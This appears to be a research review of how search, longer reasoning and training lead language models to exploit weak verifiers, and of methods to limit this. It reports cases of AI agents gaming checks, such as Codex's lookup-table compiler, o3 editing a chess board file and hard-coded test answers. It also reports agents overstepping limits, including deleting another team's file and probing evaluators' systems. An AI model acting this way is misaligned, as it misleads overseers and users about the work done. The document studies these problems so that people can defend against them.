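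A search can discard every correct partial solution without exploiting any flaw in the verifier. The verifier may score an unusual but correct first step too low, so the search keeps wrong steps with unremarkable scores instead. The search then ends with no correct answer to submit, and even a perfect final check can't help.

Choosing partial solutions by the verifier's ranking sometimes worked worse than choosing them almost at random. When Yu and colleagues chose with only a very slight preference for high scores, the chance of keeping a right one rose by 6 percentage points on the competition problems. The top-scoring candidates may have been so similar that they tended to be wrong together.

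In the comparison with repeated sampling, guided search always kept one candidate in eight, so selection at each step did not get stricter as the budget grew. Guided search probably fell behind because it kept building on the same few beginnings, whereas repeated sampling started afresh each time. The researchers also made selection stricter by choosing eight partial solutions from a growing number of candidates. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

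### Easy problems and hard ones

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a similar guided search but measured whether its final answer was right. They used Google's PaLM 2 model, a process reward model and 500 competition mathematics problems. They compared guided search with a form of best-of-N that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. Guided search did better with small budgets but fell behind as the budget approached 256 solutions.

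The average hid large differences between problems. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, guided search became less accurate as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, guided search consistently beat best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

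Snell and colleagues found signs that guided search was exploiting the reward model. Some of the chosen solutions repeated steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. They suggest that on easy problems the reward model's judgements are mostly right, so further optimisation mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the language model rarely writes a right answer unaided, and guidance helps it find one.

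These results conflict on whether the harm is greatest on hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues found the highest share of false positives on hard tasks. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with the outcome value model, guided search trailed repeated sampling by 3 points on the easiest of five difficulty levels and by 24 on the hardest. But Snell and colleagues saw accuracy fall on the easy problems.

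Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. On an easy problem, almost any method will produce at least one right answer in 32 attempts, so coverage can't differ much between methods. But accuracy can fall a lot if the search chooses a wrong answer over the many right ones. On a hard problem, coverage can differ greatly between methods, but accuracy starts near zero and can hardly fall. Hard problems therefore have the largest share of wrong answers among those a verifier accepts, but a search is most likely to make a model's answers worse on problems the model could already solve.

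Snell and colleagues also tried letting the model write up to three further steps before the verifier scored a partial solution. This did worse than the other methods given the same amount of compute. Looking three steps ahead takes four times as much compute per candidate, so the search could try far fewer candidates. The verifier's scores were also still estimates, since most of these continuations ended before the final answer.

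### Seven verifiers on the same problems

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the verifier while keeping the problems and the language model the same. TheT experiment used 28 programming contest problems and Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model's success rate on each problem, measured over 512 attempts, ranged from 0.2 to 69 per cent.

The weakest of the seven verifiers accepted every program. The strongest ran about 40 tests per problem, and its results also defined which programs counted as correct. Three others used tests chosen to reject about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the model's wrong programs. Rejecting 75 per cent took fewer than two tests per problem on average, so most wrong programs were easy to catch. Of the remaining two, one used the contest's public tests, about three per problem, and the other used its private tests,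 about 38 per problem.

Yoshiyama and colleagues found that drawing more programs improved the results mainly when the verifier was strong. They scored each method by the share of its accepted programs that were right, or as zero if it accepted none. The pass/fail formula predicts this result. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's programs are right and the verifier accepts all of them.

| Wrong programs rejected | Expected score, 8 samples | Expected score, 100 samples |
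|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 16% | 17% |
| 99% | 33% | 84% |
| All | 34% | 99% |

Further sampling hardly changes the score with a weak verifier, because it almost always accepts at least one of the first eight programs. A strong verifier often rejects all eight, so more samples give it a chance to find a right one. Even when a verifier rejects three-quarters of wrong programs, five out of six of the programs it accepts in this example are wrong.

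The researchers also tested a form of voting, which runs the programs on the same inputs and chooses the behaviour most of them share. Voting improved overall with more samples, but on 18 of the 28 problems a wrong behaviour was more common than the right one. On such problems, more samples make a simple vote more likely to choose a wrong program, even though no program has a misleadingly high score.

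### How many samples before search does harm

| Study | Search | Where harm appeared | Reading of "faster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Best-of-N | Above 400 samples | Decline |
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-N | Later for larger reward models | Decline |
| Stroebl and colleagues | First program to pass | After five attempts or fewer, with a penalty of 4 | First arrival and false share |
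| Yu and colleagues | Guided search | Behind repeated sampling by 4 to 16 solutions | None, since it measures coverage |
| Snell and colleagues | Guided search | Between 4 and 256 solutions, on easy problems | Decline |
| Yoshiyama and colleagues | All programs that pass | No decline reported | False share |

Guided search can select for high verifier scores far more strongly than best-of-N does, even if it finishes only a few solutions, so the number of complete solutions is a poor measure of its strength. Best-of-400 can make a particular solution at most 400 times as likely as in a single draw. A search that keeps one candidate in eight at each of five steps can make a solution up to 8^5, or about 33,000, times as common as in repeated sampling.

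For best-of-N, the turning point depends on the evaluator, so 400 is not a general limit. Yano and colleagues found that with a much newer reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems was still rising at 8,192 samples. This fits the later peaks that Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models, although the problems and the models answering them also differed.

All three studies in which the chosen answers got worse used graded scores from a trained model. With such scores, a wrong answer found late can outscore and replace a right one found earlier. A pass/fail test scores all passing answers the same, so it can't rank a later one higher.

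## Do reasoning models turn to the flaws when they think or work for longer?

In best-of-N and guided search, a separate program chooses among a language model's answers. A reasoning model also does its own search, in which it can try an approach, check it, drop it and try another before submitting an answer. During this search, the evaluator is the model's own estimate of what will pass. That estimate may come from test files the model can read, instructions that describe the scoring, or training in which a checker rewarded some kinds of answer.

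Best-of-N can raise the chance of a rare exploit only so far. That limit doesn't apply to a reasoning model that finds a weak test and writes an exploit for it. But a reasoning model can also find an exploit and not use it, whereas best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring sample.

How often a model cheats therefore depends on how often it finds a flaw and how often it uses the flaws it finds. Longer thinking could raise the first and lower the second. If a model finds a flaw in 20 per cent of tasks and uses it in half of those, it cheats in 10 per cent of tasks. If longer thinking lets it find a flaw in 60 per cent of tasks but it uses the flaw in only a tenth of those, it cheats in 6 per cent.

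### Lists of trains instead of rules

Many reasoning models have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how long they think. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) varied this setting for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

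A weak checker tests only whether the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right label. An answer can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other features, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names does not. Helff and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the weak checker but failed the stricter one.

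GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. It also found more real rules at higher effort. The table's counts of real rules are estimates based on the rounded accuracy figures in the paper.

| Model and effort | Tokens per puzzle | Real rules | Shortcuts | Shortcuts among answers the weak checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low | 1,200 | about 550 | 0 | 0% |
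| GPT-5-mini, medium | 4,900 | about 680 | 32 | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 13,100 | about 795 | 84 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 9,400 | about 820 | 4 | under 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 6,200 | about 470 | 368 | 44% |

High effort gave the user about 250 more real rules than low effort, so this is not overoptimisation. But shortcuts made up a growing share of the extra accepted answers: about a fifth of those added at medium effort and nearly a third of those added at high effort.

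The pass/fail formula for repeated sampling can't predict this change, because it treats the false positive rate as fixed. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5-mini at low effort gave about 230 wrong answers, and the weak checker rejected all of them. At high effort it gave about 140 wrong answers, and the same checker accepted 59. The false positive rate rose from zero to about 42 per cent because the model gave a different kind of wrong answer at high effort.

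Long reasoning alone did not produce shortcuts. The open model OLMo-3 32B wrote about 16,000 tokens per puzzle, more than GPT-5-mini at high effort, and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training but more reinforcement learning, took 13 shortcuts. The models that had no reinforcement learning with automatic checkers took none, including three reasoning models from the Ministral family. For the closed models, Helff and colleagues had to presume which training methods the developers used.

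To directly test the effect of training, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on such puzzles, one with each checker. In the copy trained with the weak checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The strict checker's reward then levelled off while the weak checker's kept rising, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that training with a weak checker can lead a model to take shortcuts, although the experiment used one small model.

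All of these results come from one family of puzzles, in which the shortcut is easy to write and works every time. The rise with effort comes from a single model. In other tasks, a flaw may be harder to find than a solution.

### Effort in eight other settings

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, used a wider range of tasks. In one, a customer service agent could raise its ratings by sending the feedback link only to satisfied customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. Other tasks included programming problems with one wrong test and multiple-choice questions whose prompt named a wrong answer that would score well.

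The study compared six models at low and high effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. All six models exploited flaws more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three. If effort made no difference and the results were independent, all six would show an increase about once in 64 times. However, the models faced the same eight settings, so their results are not fully independent.

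The average also combines increases and decreases. More effort reduced cheating in at least one setting for every model. In the sales setting, it made the two Claude models cheat less and made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more. The Claude models also cheated at least as often with reasoning off as with high effort, so their cheating rates did not rise steadily with more thinking.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest why more thinking could either reduce or increase cheating. If a model cheats on impulse and its reasoning is mostly well-intentioned, more thinking gives it a chance to reconsider, but if the cheating results from reasoning, more thinking should make it more common. Several of their settings also leave the model little to discover about the flaw. When the prompt names the wrong answer that will score well, more effort can only affect whether the model gives that answer.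 This may partly explain why the average effect was weak.

### Agents that work for longer

Coding agents can search for hours, writing a program, running tests and revising it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one might join them, group the result and filter it in one query. Zhao and colleagues defined the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

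An outer search program selected which version of the code the agent revised next. More search steps did not close the gap. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps. The 90th-percentile gap, the threshold for the worst tenth of runs, stayed high throughout and often grew. With one search strategy that kept the best version so far, the typical gap was flatter but never reached zero.

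In one Codex run, search made a program worse. The task was to write a C compiler. At one step, Codex wrote a real compiler of about 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. At another, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version compiled nothing and only looked up each input in the table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex found this exploit, but the outer search, a separate program, selected it over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

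Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not handle columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking, although their measure counts it.

A program with ordinary bugs would also have a gap, even if it wasn't written to exploit the tests. Suppose each feature works in 95 per cent of situations, independently of the others. The program will pass about 95 per cent of the single-feature tests but only 77 per cent of the hidden tests that combine five features (0.95^5). This 18-point gap comes from unfinished work and the greater difficulty of the hidden tests. Even the real C compiler had a gap of 10 points.

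This also affects how to read two other results. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which could mean that they exploit less or that they write code with fewer bugs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, which would fit with features having more ways to interact badly in larger programs. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do the work once the tests required it. On the C compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points.

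The gap can also grow while the programs improve as the search goes on, if the hidden score rises more slowly than the visible one.

Hidden tests can miss exploits as well as overcount them. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reviewed Claude Code's answers to 145 programming problems. Six answers passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of these were honest attempts, one had test answers written into the code, and three used rules of thumb that worked only on some inputs. Three other answers that used such rules passed every test, including the hidden ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting flaws whose use a program can detect, so researchers don't have to infer exploitation from a gap between visible and hidden test results.

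*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) measured the value of the final product after different amounts of work. Agents had to make a language model run faster on one graphics processor. The researchers gave any run that failed or broke the rules a score of 1.0, the same as the slow version the agents started with.

| Model | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.05 | 1.24 | not stated | 1.35 |
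| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.42 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.24 |

The two stronger models did no better, and slightly worse, when they worked beyond two hours. The researchers attribute the decline partly to more failed or invalid runs, including some flagged for reward hacking. In the main experiment, which gave 15 agent configurations two hours each, the check for rule-breaking flagged 11 of 180 runs. One server reported a speed of 118 million tokens per second. But agents also replaced working versions with broken ones. The decline after two hours was much smaller than the standard error of about 1.0 in both models' two-hour scores, so it is better evidence that extra time stopped helping than that it did harm.

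### Cheating rates and capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the rate at which models tried to cheat did not clearly rise or fall with capability, though more capable models might be expected to cheat more if a more powerful search tends to find flaws. In its tests, models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. AISI concludes that the details of training have a large influence. Its figures are lower bounds, because the automatic monitor may have missed some cheating.

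The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. Some scenarios involve behavior other than fooling a test. In one, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

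| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so being better at finding flaws doesn't necessarily make a model exploit them more. Cheating rates also differ almost eightfold among Google's models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of thinking for longer, because the models differ in training, ability and much else.

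Other comparisons give mixed results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an analysis by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. The pattern was similar on ImpossibleBench, a set of deliberately impossible coding tasks, except among Claude models. On software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup.

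Testing models on a fixed set of tasks could also hide a change in cheating. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time, but they point out that newer models may cheat less on a given benchmark only because they can now solve it. Those models could be cheating on harder tasks instead.

### Tasks with no true solution

On an impossible task, no candidate is a true solution, so any answer the verifier accepts is false, however rarely the verifier makes mistakes. A longer search can only find flaws in the verifier or end without an accepted answer.

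The research group Palisade told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game and hacked the chess environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

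Some impossible tasks arise by accident. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. In one, any pair of numbers that met a condition was a valid answer, but for the input 1 the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex wrote test answers into its code on four of the nine problems, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others, and Claude Code did so on three, compared with 2.1 per cent. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

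Impossible tasks have no solutions to find, so high rates on them show what a model does when honest work cannot pass, not whether search finds flaws before solutions. What it does depends partly on whether it has another way to finish. In the setting where one task file was empty, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip any task they couldn't solve. The share of runs with an invented answer fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. A similar option worked less well on the programming problems with a wrong test.

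A task that is nearly impossible for one model can also be manageable for another. On the 250 hardest train puzzles, GPT-5-nano found a real rule for only 3 per cent and gave shortcuts for 184. GPT-5 found real rules for half of them and gave one shortcut. GPT-5-nano may therefore have given more shortcuts partly because it was stuck more often.

### Did the search find more?

Three things could explain a rise in cheating as models work for longer. A longer search may find more flaws, training may have given the model a habit of using them, or the tasks that take longest may also be the hardest to do honestly.

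One way to test the first is to show the model a flaw, so that it no longer has to search. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Evidently, many agents that did not cheat on their own would do so once they had an example.

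Besides revealing a flaw, seeing an example of a cheat changed how willing agents were to use one. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied it if it was marked as accepted, but only 34 per cent cheated if it was marked as rejected by an AI reviewer. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had previously seen an empty record.

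The models' written reasoning gives conflicting evidence on whether cheating follows from deliberate search. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit justification in 72 per cent of cheating episodes, often presenting the cheating as a way to save time. AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Those models may still have searched for a way to cheat, because written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

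### Did training instil the habit?

Researchers can test whether cheating is a trained habit by giving the same tasks to versions of a model from before and after training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model R1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of cheating by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits this training's emphasis on mathematics and code.

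Training also makes models more capable, and some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat at all. Thaman found cheating rates of 0.6 per cent for V3 and 13.9 per cent for another DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, but all of their training after the initial stage was different. Helff and colleagues' experiment avoids both problems because their two copies had the same training except for the checker.

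Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned small models on data in which 0 to 100 per cent of the examples showed reward hacking. They then measured internal activity associated with reward hacking at different lengths of reasoning. In Llama and Falcon models trained with 5 or 10 per cent of such examples, reasoning before answering increased this activity. In models trained without them, the activity stayed low at every length. The effect was weak or reversed in Qwen models. This suggests that longer reasoning can amplify a tendency that training has already created, although the study did not measure how often longer reasoning led to cheating.

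### Or did honest work cost more?

Thaman tested the third explanation by making tasks harder without changing the ways to cheat. The hard versions had more data, misleading files and tighter limits on time and memory. All 13 models cheated more on them. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes complex enough compared with the shortcut.

But harder tasks also take longer. Successful honest runs used a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so an agent had nearly twice as many opportunities to come across a flaw on the hard tasks. The table shows what would happen if the chance of cheating per tool call were the same in both versions.

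| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks, same chance per call | Hard tasks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

For the four reasoning models at the bottom, longer runs alone could explain the whole increase. For the other three, the measured rates are higher than this calculation predicts, so more of the increase could be due to cost. The calculation is rough because it applies one median to every model and because individual increases from near zero could be chance.

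Thaman also found that when agents had to complete a chain of tasks, cheating rose sharply at chains of five and then levelled off. Length does not explain this pattern, because a constant chance of cheating per step would have produced a steadier rise. The fifth task was the first whose result the agents could not check themselves, since the grader used hidden data.

To separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of working longer, researchers could give agents the same number of tool calls on easy and hard versions of a task and tell them about the flaw at the start. Any remaining difference in how often agents exploited the flaw would come from the difficulty of honest work. To separate the effect of thinking longer from habits learned in training, researchers could run Helff and colleagues' two trained copies at several levels of effort. If shortcuts increased with effort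 only in the copy trained with the weak checker, longer thinking would be amplifying a learned habit, but if they increased in both, it would be leading models to shortcuts that training had not rewarded.

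## Can evaluators be repaired faster than search breaks them?

Developers who discover an evaluator flaw can usually fix it. After seeing GenProg's empty-list program, for example, they could add a test that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The search might then find another exploit, such as a program that stores the answers to the tests. An evaluator therefore stays useful only if developers fix its flaws faster than the search finds new ones. Developers can slow the search by limiting how strongly it optimizes for high scores, or they can improve the evaluator.

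### Stopping near the peak

The simplest way to limit best-of-N is to stop drawing samples near the point where true value begins to fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a method called HedgeTune that estimates this point. It needs one batch of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The highest of n random percentiles has the probability density n·u^(n−1), so the expected true value of the chosen answer is

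f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where r(u) is the average true value of answers at percentile u. One batch is therefore enough to predict the result for any number of samples.

Suppose an answer at percentile u of the evaluator's scores is right with probability u, except that all answers in the top 5 per cent are wrong. A single random answer is right 45 per cent of the time. If we sample several answers and keep the one the evaluator scores highest, accuracy peaks at 62 per cent with four samples and falls to 7 per cent with 50.

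Khalaf and colleagues state that f has at most one turning point for any bounded true value, which would make the peak easy to find. This seems too strong. Suppose answers are correct if the evaluator scores them below the 50th percentile, wrong from there to the 99th, correct from the 99th to the 99.99th, and wrong above that. Accuracy then falls from 51 per cent with one sample to 7 per cent with six, rises to 94 per cent with 500 and drops to 37 per cent with 10,000. HedgeTune could settle on the wrong turning point here, though real reward models may rarely be this irregular.

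Stopping early also loses any true solutions that further samples would have found. A single sample limit for all problems is a compromise, because the best-scoring wrong answer overtakes the best-scoring right one after a different number of samples on each problem.

### Soft selection

Soft selection, which also helped the simulated robot arm, picks one of the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. HedgeTune can use the same calibration data to choose λ, which controls how strongly soft selection favours higher-scoring answers.

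Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy score equal to the true value except in the top 5 per cent of scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection achieved a true value about 10 per cent higher than best-of-N did.

They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done. Where best-of-N's performance rose and then fell, tuned soft selection reached the peak and stayed there. It did about as well as best-of-N stopped at the right point, but used more samples. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, so the system returned a random answer regardless of the scores.

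### Marking down uncertain answers

Pessimistic selection limits how much the search can rely on scores that may be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse when N is large. Up to constant factors, they show that its answer falls short of the ideal by at most

R × exp(−N/C) + √(N × ε²).

R is the highest possible reward, and C is the largest factor by which an ideal system would raise the probability of any answer. ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. More samples shrink the first term, which reflects the risk of never drawing a good answer. But they increase the second term because a larger search can select rarer answers, on which the reward model's errors may be much larger than average.

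Huang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, (score − threshold) / β),

with the threshold set so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This makes any answer at most about R/β times as likely as in a single draw, whereas with best-of-N the limit is N and grows with the search. True value can still slip from an early peak, but it has a guaranteed minimum that does not fall as N grows.

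The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics, compared with a single answer. Each method had a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

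Pessimism prevented the loss with the smallest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. The comparison somewhat favours pessimism, because the researchers reported the best value of β for each setting.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this method is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. Their own method, called caution, lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the score. This takes about as much compute as scoring the answer.

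The network was trained only on school mathematics problems, then tested on these and two harder sets. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
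| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline, but on both harder sets the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Because the method favours familiar answers, it can also discard a correct one that takes an unusual approach. Some of the gain may come from ranking badly formatted answers lower. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required format, and caution moved it down to 996th.

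### More compute for checking

All these methods leave the evaluator's flaws in place. Developers can instead use some of the search compute for better checking. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had the now long-outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question, then judge each one repeatedly. The system averaged the verdicts. When several answers had nearly the same top score, the model compared them in pairs.

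| Problems | One answer | Most common of 200 | Best after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 competition (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was right, and 124 were the same wrong number. Checking gave the right answer an average score of 98 per cent and that wrong answer 36 per cent.

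When the researchers looked only at questions with at least one right answer among the samples, sampling more answers made the system more likely to choose a right one. This is the opposite of what the optimizer's curse would lead us to expect, which is that checking should get harder as the number of wrong answers grows. The researchers suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. The checking took a lot of compute, with up to 50 checks per answer, or 10,000 per question.

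Checking a few answers thoroughly can also work better than checking many lightly. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) used reasoning models to examine each step of a solution separately. With the same total compute, choosing among eight answers this way beat choosing among 64 with conventional reward models by 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on web research, making the verifier check for longer raised the accuracy of a system built on the model K2 from 10 to 20 per cent.

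More checking helps less if every check makes the same mistake. Iyengar's vote of nine AI judges, for example, accepted more wrong mathematics answers than a single judge did. Adding a different kind of check may be more useful. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled attempts at tasks in a simulated smartphone. When an AI judge worked alone, 47 per cent of the attempts it accepted were wrong. When a verifier combined an AI judge with exact checks of each action and its timing, only 1 per cent of the attempts it accepted were wrong, and it also accepted more of the correct ones.

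### A stronger verifier with an incomplete rubric

In training, a model can adapt to its verifier over hundreds of steps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. An AI verifier decided which criteria each answer met, and the model's reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They compared a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76 to 82 per cent of criteria, with a strong one, which agreed on 92 per cent.

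Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits overall, but both made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

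On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier lost a quarter of its gain after step 200. Its reward kept rising, so the reward gave no sign that training should stop. The researchers found a better signal by using the model's own probabilities to measure how much less likely it was to write its rubric-guided answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

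Better verification did not fix omissions in the rubrics. After medical training with the strong verifier, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. The answers met the stated requirement but missed the intended one, like a correct Lean proof of the wrong theorem. The stronger verifier still more than halved the loss in overall quality.

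### Searching for the flaws first

Developers can also use search to find an evaluator's flaws before they rely on it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) does this with three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block each exploit that works, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

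Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both the hacker and the fixer, then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired verifiers without seeing their code. They used KernelBench, in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks.

| Test with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | 62% succeed | 0% |
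| KernelBench, its own exploits | 76% succeed | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits | 50% succeed | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, its own exploits | 39% succeed | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% pass | 65% |

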